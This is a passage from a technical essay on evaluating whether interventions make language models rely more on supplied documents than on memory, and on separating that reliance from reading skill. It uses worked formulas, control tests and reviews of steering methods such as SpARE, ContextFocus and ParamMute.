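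This kind of dependence biases the estimate of u. Suppose half the documents are easy, with r = 0.9 and u = 1, and half are hard, with r = 0.5 and u = 0.6. The averages are r = 0.7 and u = 0.8, so the formula predicts that the model will give the document's answer 56% of the time. The real rate is (0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 2 = 60%. Dividing 60% by the average r gives u = 0.86, which is above the true average of 0.8 because the model relies on documents more often when they are easy to read.

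Reliance also varies with how the altered document is written. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies. In one, which swapped names in existing passages, models ignored the document about 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, they followed it about 96% of the time. The studies used different models, so the writing may not explain the whole gap. But r clearly depends on the documents as well as the model, so a tester can't measure it on one set of documents and assume that it holds for another.

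The last assumption concerns guessing. If a model can guess 45% of the answers without the stories instead of 25%, A scores 94.5% and B 89%, and the gap between them shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.5. Running the questions without their stories gives the guessing rate, g, and the tester can correct for it:

u = (score − g) ÷ (1 − g)

No correction helps if the stories are so easy that both versions of the model answer nearly everything.

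### The control overlaps with the target

An intervention meant to raise faithfulness should not change a model's scores on school mathematics, but it may change scores on a reading test. The intervention is meant to make the model use supplied text, which the model must also do to score well on the reading test.

Let s be the model's reliance on the stories, and suppose that it guesses when it doesn't rely on them. Then:

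reading control = 0.25 + 0.75 × s × u

If s rises from 0.9 to 1 while u stays at 0.9, the score rises from 85.8% to 92.5%, although the model reads no better. A fall in s would likewise lower the score even if the model read just as well. If s rises from 0.9 to 1 while u falls from 0.9 to 0.81, the score stays at 85.8%, so the control doesn't detect that the model has lost a tenth of its reading skill.

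Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) added text to multiple-choice questions and counted the answers that changed. On medical exam questions, inserting blank space after a sentence left the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model at 73.4%, because it corrected 1.4% of the answers and made another 1.4% wrong. For a small OLMo model, blank space corrected 18.8% and made 15.3% wrong, but the total shows only the net gain of 3.5 points.

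Yu and colleagues test whether such a gain has a consistent direction. For each question, they measure how far the log-probability of the right option exceeds that of the best wrong one, before and after the change. They then randomly flip the direction of each shift, keeping its size, and count how many answers would have been corrected or spoiled. They repeat this 1,000 times. A real improvement should correct more answers than the random shifts do without spoiling more. Explanations written by a stronger model raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model by 9.3 points, but the gain failed this test because the explanations also spoiled more answers than the random shifts did. A tester could apply the same method to a reading control. If the control score stayed the same but many answers changed, that would be a reason to read those answers.

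The reading control is still useful despite the overlap, but a tester can't interpret it on its own. Two more tests help. Closed-book questions show whether k has changed, which matters because a model can give the remembered answer less often without relying more on the document. If an intervention halves k from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves r at 0.6, the remembered answer falls from 32% to 16% and the memorisation ratio improves from 0.37 to 0.23, but only because the model can recall fewer facts. A general test, such as mathematics, shows whether the damage extends beyond documents and facts.

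### Reading the pattern

The table gives the most likely explanation for some common combinations of results. "Same" means any change is smaller than a margin the tester chose in advance.

| Altered documents: document's answer | Altered documents: remembered answer | Reading control | Closed-book | General test | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | same | same | same | More reliance, as with A |
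| up | down | down | same | same | More reliance and worse reading, as with B |
| up | down | up | same | same | More reliance on every kind of text, perhaps with better reading |
| up | same | up | same | same | Better reading, or replies that are easier to score |
| same | down | same | down | same | Lost memories, with no more reliance |
| up | down | same | same | down | More reliance, with damage outside reading |
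| down | down | down | same | same | Needless abstention or worse reading |
| down | down | down | down | down | Broad damage, such as replies that repeat themselves or break off |

The second row is stronger evidence of damaged reading than a fall in the control alone. For lost reliance to explain the fall, the model would have to rely less on the control's stories while relying more on altered documents. That could happen if an intervention affected only texts resembling its training examples, but a loss of reading skill is more likely.

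In the third row, the model's earlier mistakes can help separate the two explanations. If it used to choose options that it also favours without the story, such as "ate them", it probably wasn't relying on the story enough. If it used to choose events from the wrong part of the story, it was relying on the story but misreading it. Fewer mistakes of the first kind would suggest more reliance, and fewer of the second kind would suggest better reading.

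Counting abstentions separately is usually enough to interpret the seventh row. The sixth row resembles the results for Goyal and Daumé's supervised vector, which raised faithfulness and closed-book accuracy slightly but drastically lowered the model's score on general knowledge.

### The same question under four conditions

These comparisons use different questions for each test, so a difference in difficulty can look like a difference in skill. A stronger design asks the same questions with no document, a true document, an altered document and an insufficient one. The formulas predict the first three results, given here for the basketball question and others like it:

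| Condition | What the tester counts | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | "Arkansas" | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| True document | "Arkansas" | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Altered document | "Duke" | 54% | 72% | 72% |
| Altered document | "Arkansas" | 32% | 16% | 8% |
| Insufficient document | abstentions, and "Arkansas" | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

The true documents distinguish model A from model B without any stories. A model can get "Arkansas" right by reading it in the document or by remembering it, so its accuracy is r × u + (1 − r) × k, where r is how often it relies on the document, u is its accuracy when it reads, and k is its accuracy when it remembers. B relies on memory less often than A and also reads worse, so its accuracy is six points lower than A's on ordinary documents, which are what users mostly supply.

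The design also provides a check on the formulas, because accuracy with true documents should equal the sum of the two rates with altered documents, as in 54% + 32% = 86%. If accuracy is clearly higher than the sum, the altered documents are causing some other behavior, such as the abstentions Basmov and colleagues saw, and estimates of r and u from those documents will be wrong.

The formulas have no term for abstention, so they make no prediction for insufficient documents. These documents are still necessary because a model that takes a name from any document would have a high r on altered documents, and its fault would show only on documents without the answer.

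An insufficient document can be hard to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes EchoQA, a test whose documents are sufficient only when combined with what the model knows. For example, a report might name the champions only as "the team from Fayetteville". The answer "Arkansas" then comes from both the report and the model's knowledge. The formulas assign each answer to one source, so they don't cover this case. The tester has to remove such clues or score these documents separately.

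Existing tests include most of the conditions needed to separate reliance on the document from reading skill. In FutureBench, by Lai and Huang, models answer each question without a passage and with true, false and inconclusive passages. PFaithBench has all three kinds of passage for part of its collection and lacks only the questions without a passage. Neither measures reading skill independently of what the model remembers, so a set of invented stories would still be useful.

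### Keeping only the facts the model knows

An altered document conflicts with a model's memory only if the model knows the original fact, so many testers keep only the questions the model can answer without a document. For these questions, k is close to 1 and r is 1 minus the share of remembered answers, but selecting questions this way introduces other problems.

Models follow documents least on facts they already know. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, asked a model each question five times without a document and grouped the questions by how often it gave its most common answer. They then supplied a document that contradicted that answer. When the answer had appeared only once in five tries, the model repeated it in 3% of replies. As agreement among the five tries increased, the model gave its remembered answer more often and the document's answer less often. A test restricted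 to facts the model knows well will therefore give a lower r than a user with ordinary documents would see. Such a test probably also contains more famous people and places than users ask about, and *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) mentions a study of how a subject's prominence in the training data affects whether a model uses the document or its memory.

The filter can also change the mix of questions. When Huang and colleagues required the same answer at least three times out of five, they kept 85% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA but only 30% of the questions about news articles in NewsQA. A combined score would then mostly reflect performance on the quiz questions.

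Selecting the questions a model answers correctly in one closed-book run also keeps some that it got right by luck. Suppose a model always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 200 correctly half the time and always gets the other 100 wrong. The selection keeps about 800 questions. If the tester runs the same model again on those 800, it gets about 750 right, or 94%. An intervention that did nothing would therefore seem to have lowered closed-book accuracy by six points. The tester can correct for this by running the unmodified model again after the selection and using the new score as the baseline.

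Asking each question several times helps only if the rule for passing is strict. A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 50% chance of passing if the rule requires at least three correct answers out of five, the same as with one attempt, but only a 3% chance if it requires all five. A stricter rule worsens the bias towards famous facts, so it is worth publishing the results for the rejected questions as well.

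The tester should also choose the questions only once, using the unmodified model. Choosing again after the intervention would remove the questions about every fact the model had forgotten and so hide its memory loss.

### Looking inside the model

Another way to separate reliance from reading is to look for them in the model's internal activations. Minder and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to follow or ignore a document on request, such as one saying that Paris is in England. They then searched the activations for the part that carried this decision and found a single direction in layer 16 of 32. Setting the value along that direction to 6 made the model answer from the document, and −6 made it answer from memory.

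When this "knob" replaced the instruction in the prompt, the model correctly gave both the document's answer and the remembered one for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had instructions. The same direction also worked in a version of the model without the special training, where the figure was 73%. The answers seemed to enter the computation later, around layer 24. These results suggest that r is something real inside the model and partly separate from u.

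Turning up the knob makes a model rely more on the document but doesn't give it the skill to use what it reads. The knob worked better when the model could copy its answer from the document. For example, the model only has to repeat 7 if the text states that (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 7. If the text instead states that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to work out that (5 + 1) ÷ 2 is now 4, and models did this less well.

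Other evidence suggests that the separation is incomplete. In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, and found some features linked to answering from the document and others linked to abstaining. When they strengthened the document features, retrieval heads, the parts of the model that copy information from its input, paid more attention to the document and less to the word "Unknown" in the instructions. Reliance therefore seems to depend partly on the same parts of the model as reading, so a change to one could easily affect the other.

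Xin and colleagues also give an example of reliance without good reading. They asked what kind of movement an electron lacks in its ground state. The passage they supplied described an electron's path through a field and didn't contain the answer. The model correctly replied "Unknown". After steering, it replied "Helical trajectory", a phrase from the passage. They measured success by how many words of the reply came from the document, so this wrong answer counted as a success. Many features scored nearly 100% on this measure, which is strong evidence of reliance on the document but little evidence of skill at reading it.

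### SpARE

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used a sparse autoencoder to build a steering method called SpARE. They first trained simple classifiers (probes) to detect from a model's activations whether the document contradicted the model's memory. The probes worked best in the middle layers and could help diagnose individual failures. If a probe detects a conflict and the model still answers "Arkansas", the model probably processed the name Duke but didn't use it, which is a failure of reliance rather than reading. But the probes were trained on passages with swapped names, so they may have been detecting incoherent text instead of a conflict with memory.

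SpARE then picks out the features most closely tied to either the document or the model's memory, removes those for the unwanted source and adds those for the wanted one. On NQ-Swap, this raised how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave the document's answer from 42.7% to 77.7%. Steering the model toward its memory instead raised how often it gave the remembered answer from 26.6% to 47.5%.

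The most useful test for this purpose comes from Zhao and colleagues, who took questions that the model already answered from the document, steered it further towards the document, and counted how many of those answers it kept. Because the model was already relying on the document, any loss must have come from damage to its reading or writing. The model kept about as many answers with SpARE as with worked examples, and more with context-aware decoding. This test is close to a reading control built from the same questions, but it is an easy one because it includes only questions for which the model had already read the document correctly.

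When Zhao and colleagues removed the features for the unwanted source without adding any, the model gave neither the document's answer nor the remembered one to any question, which shows how closely the features are tied to answering itself. SpARE has not been tested on ordinary reading or general ability, and the questions used to evaluate it all have short factual answers, so it is unclear what else the full method changes.

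### ContextFocus

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, used a simpler steering vector. They took the activations for a question given with a document and an instruction to use it, subtracted the activations for the question alone, and averaged the differences over 1,501 examples. A multiplier controls how much of the vector the method adds. The table shows the multiplier's effect on 1,000 questions, which came from ConFiQA according to the paper's text but from NQ-Swap according to the table's caption.

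| Multiplier | Document's answer | Remembered answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio | Replies with obvious repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 33.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 21.7% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 36.8% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 70.7% | 17.1% | 52.9% |

Between multipliers 2 and 3, the rate at which the model gave the document's answer fell by 13.5 points, while the memorisation ratio improved slightly. As with intervention B, something other than reliance had got worse. The only side effect Anand and colleagues measured was repetition, which affected 4.2% of replies and so can't explain most of the drop. Worse reading might explain it, but in one of their examples at multiplier 3, the model names the head of Starbucks as "Brian Nic", which is the right answer cut short. The model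 had read the document correctly and failed to finish the name. A multiple-choice reading test, scored both by letter probability and by written reply, could have separated worse reading from a failure to write out the answer.

The formulas don't reliably separate reliance from reading skill either. If we guess that k was 0.8, they put reading skill at 0.58 without steering, 0.78 at multiplier 2 and 0.62 at multiplier 3. Steering is unlikely to have improved reading by 20 points. The unsteered model probably often abstained, or rejected the document without giving its own answer, and the formulas counted those replies as misreadings.

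Results on harder questions give a better hint that reading was damaged. Anand and colleagues combined steering at multiplier 2 with a prompt that presents the document as someone's opinion. On questions about a single fact, adding the prompt raised the share of answers that matched the document from 70.9% to 77.5%. On questions that need a chain of facts, it lowered that share from 54.5% to 48.9%. The share of remembered answers also fell slightly on these questions, so a shift to memory doesn't explain the drop. Adding the prompt may have made it harder for the model to combine what it read.

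### ParamMute

Huang and colleagues tried to weaken the influence of the model's memory instead of strengthening the document's. Researchers believe that feed-forward sublayers, which are part of each layer, store most of a model's facts. ParamMute switches off the eight that are most active when a model contradicts its document, and further training then teaches the model to use documents. The test questions cover facts that the model remembers wrongly and the document states correctly, which is more realistic than altering the document.

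For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate of giving the document's answer rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the rate of giving the remembered answer fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Most of the change came from the training, which gave 69.5% and 7.0% with nothing switched off.

The parts of the model that Huang and colleagues switched off seem to have done more than store facts. Switching them off, before any training, raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 28 to 262 without the document and from 7 to 47 with it. A loss of memory might explain the first rise. But if only memory had suffered, the correct answer should have become easier to predict with the document present, because the wrong memory no longer competed with it. Training then brought the perplexity with the document down to 1.6.

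It is hard to say what had been damaged. Switching off the sublayers without training still raised the share of answers matching the document to 68.6%, so the model could find the answers and may only have phrased them differently. Damage to reading is more likely when more sublayers are off. With ten or more off, the share fell sharply even after training, and Huang and colleagues suspect damage to functions other than memory.

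Huang and colleagues also collected questions on which the model's memory agreed with the document, but left them out of the main evaluation because the model already answered them faithfully. These questions would have been a natural control, since an intervention could only make the answers worse. In an appendix, they report how switching off the sublayers affected the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on these questions, but they describe the result once as a decrease and once as a mild increase. The study includes no reading test or general test.

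Results from any of these methods may not transfer to other documents. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews work on attention heads that seem to favour either the document or memory. Some heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly, and the combined effect of several interventions wasn't the sum of their separate effects. An edit that raises a model's reliance on one set of altered documents could have a different effect on another set, so evidence from inside a model can't yet replace tests of its answers.

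### Why one number is not enough

Averaging the faithfulness score and the reading control to get a single ranking can hide a drop in the reading score. In the opening example, the average is 73.3% before any intervention, 82.3% after A and 78.5% after B. A correctly ranks first, but B also appears to be an improvement of about five points, even though it lowered the reading score by 7.5 points.

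The two scores don't have the same scale. Guessing gives 25% on the reading control and almost nothing on the altered documents, so a loss of ten points in reading skill lowers the control by only 7.5 points, and that drop takes less than four points off the average of the two scores. Reliance has much more room to rise, at least in models that often ignore documents, so a method can easily offset lost reading skill in the average by increasing reliance.

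The right balance also depends on the task. Someone who looks up single facts in short, current documents might accept B, since it almost never answers from memory. Someone who compares clauses across a long contract would probably prefer A, and might prefer the unmodified model to B. Both need to see the two scores separately, rather than averaged, to make that choice.
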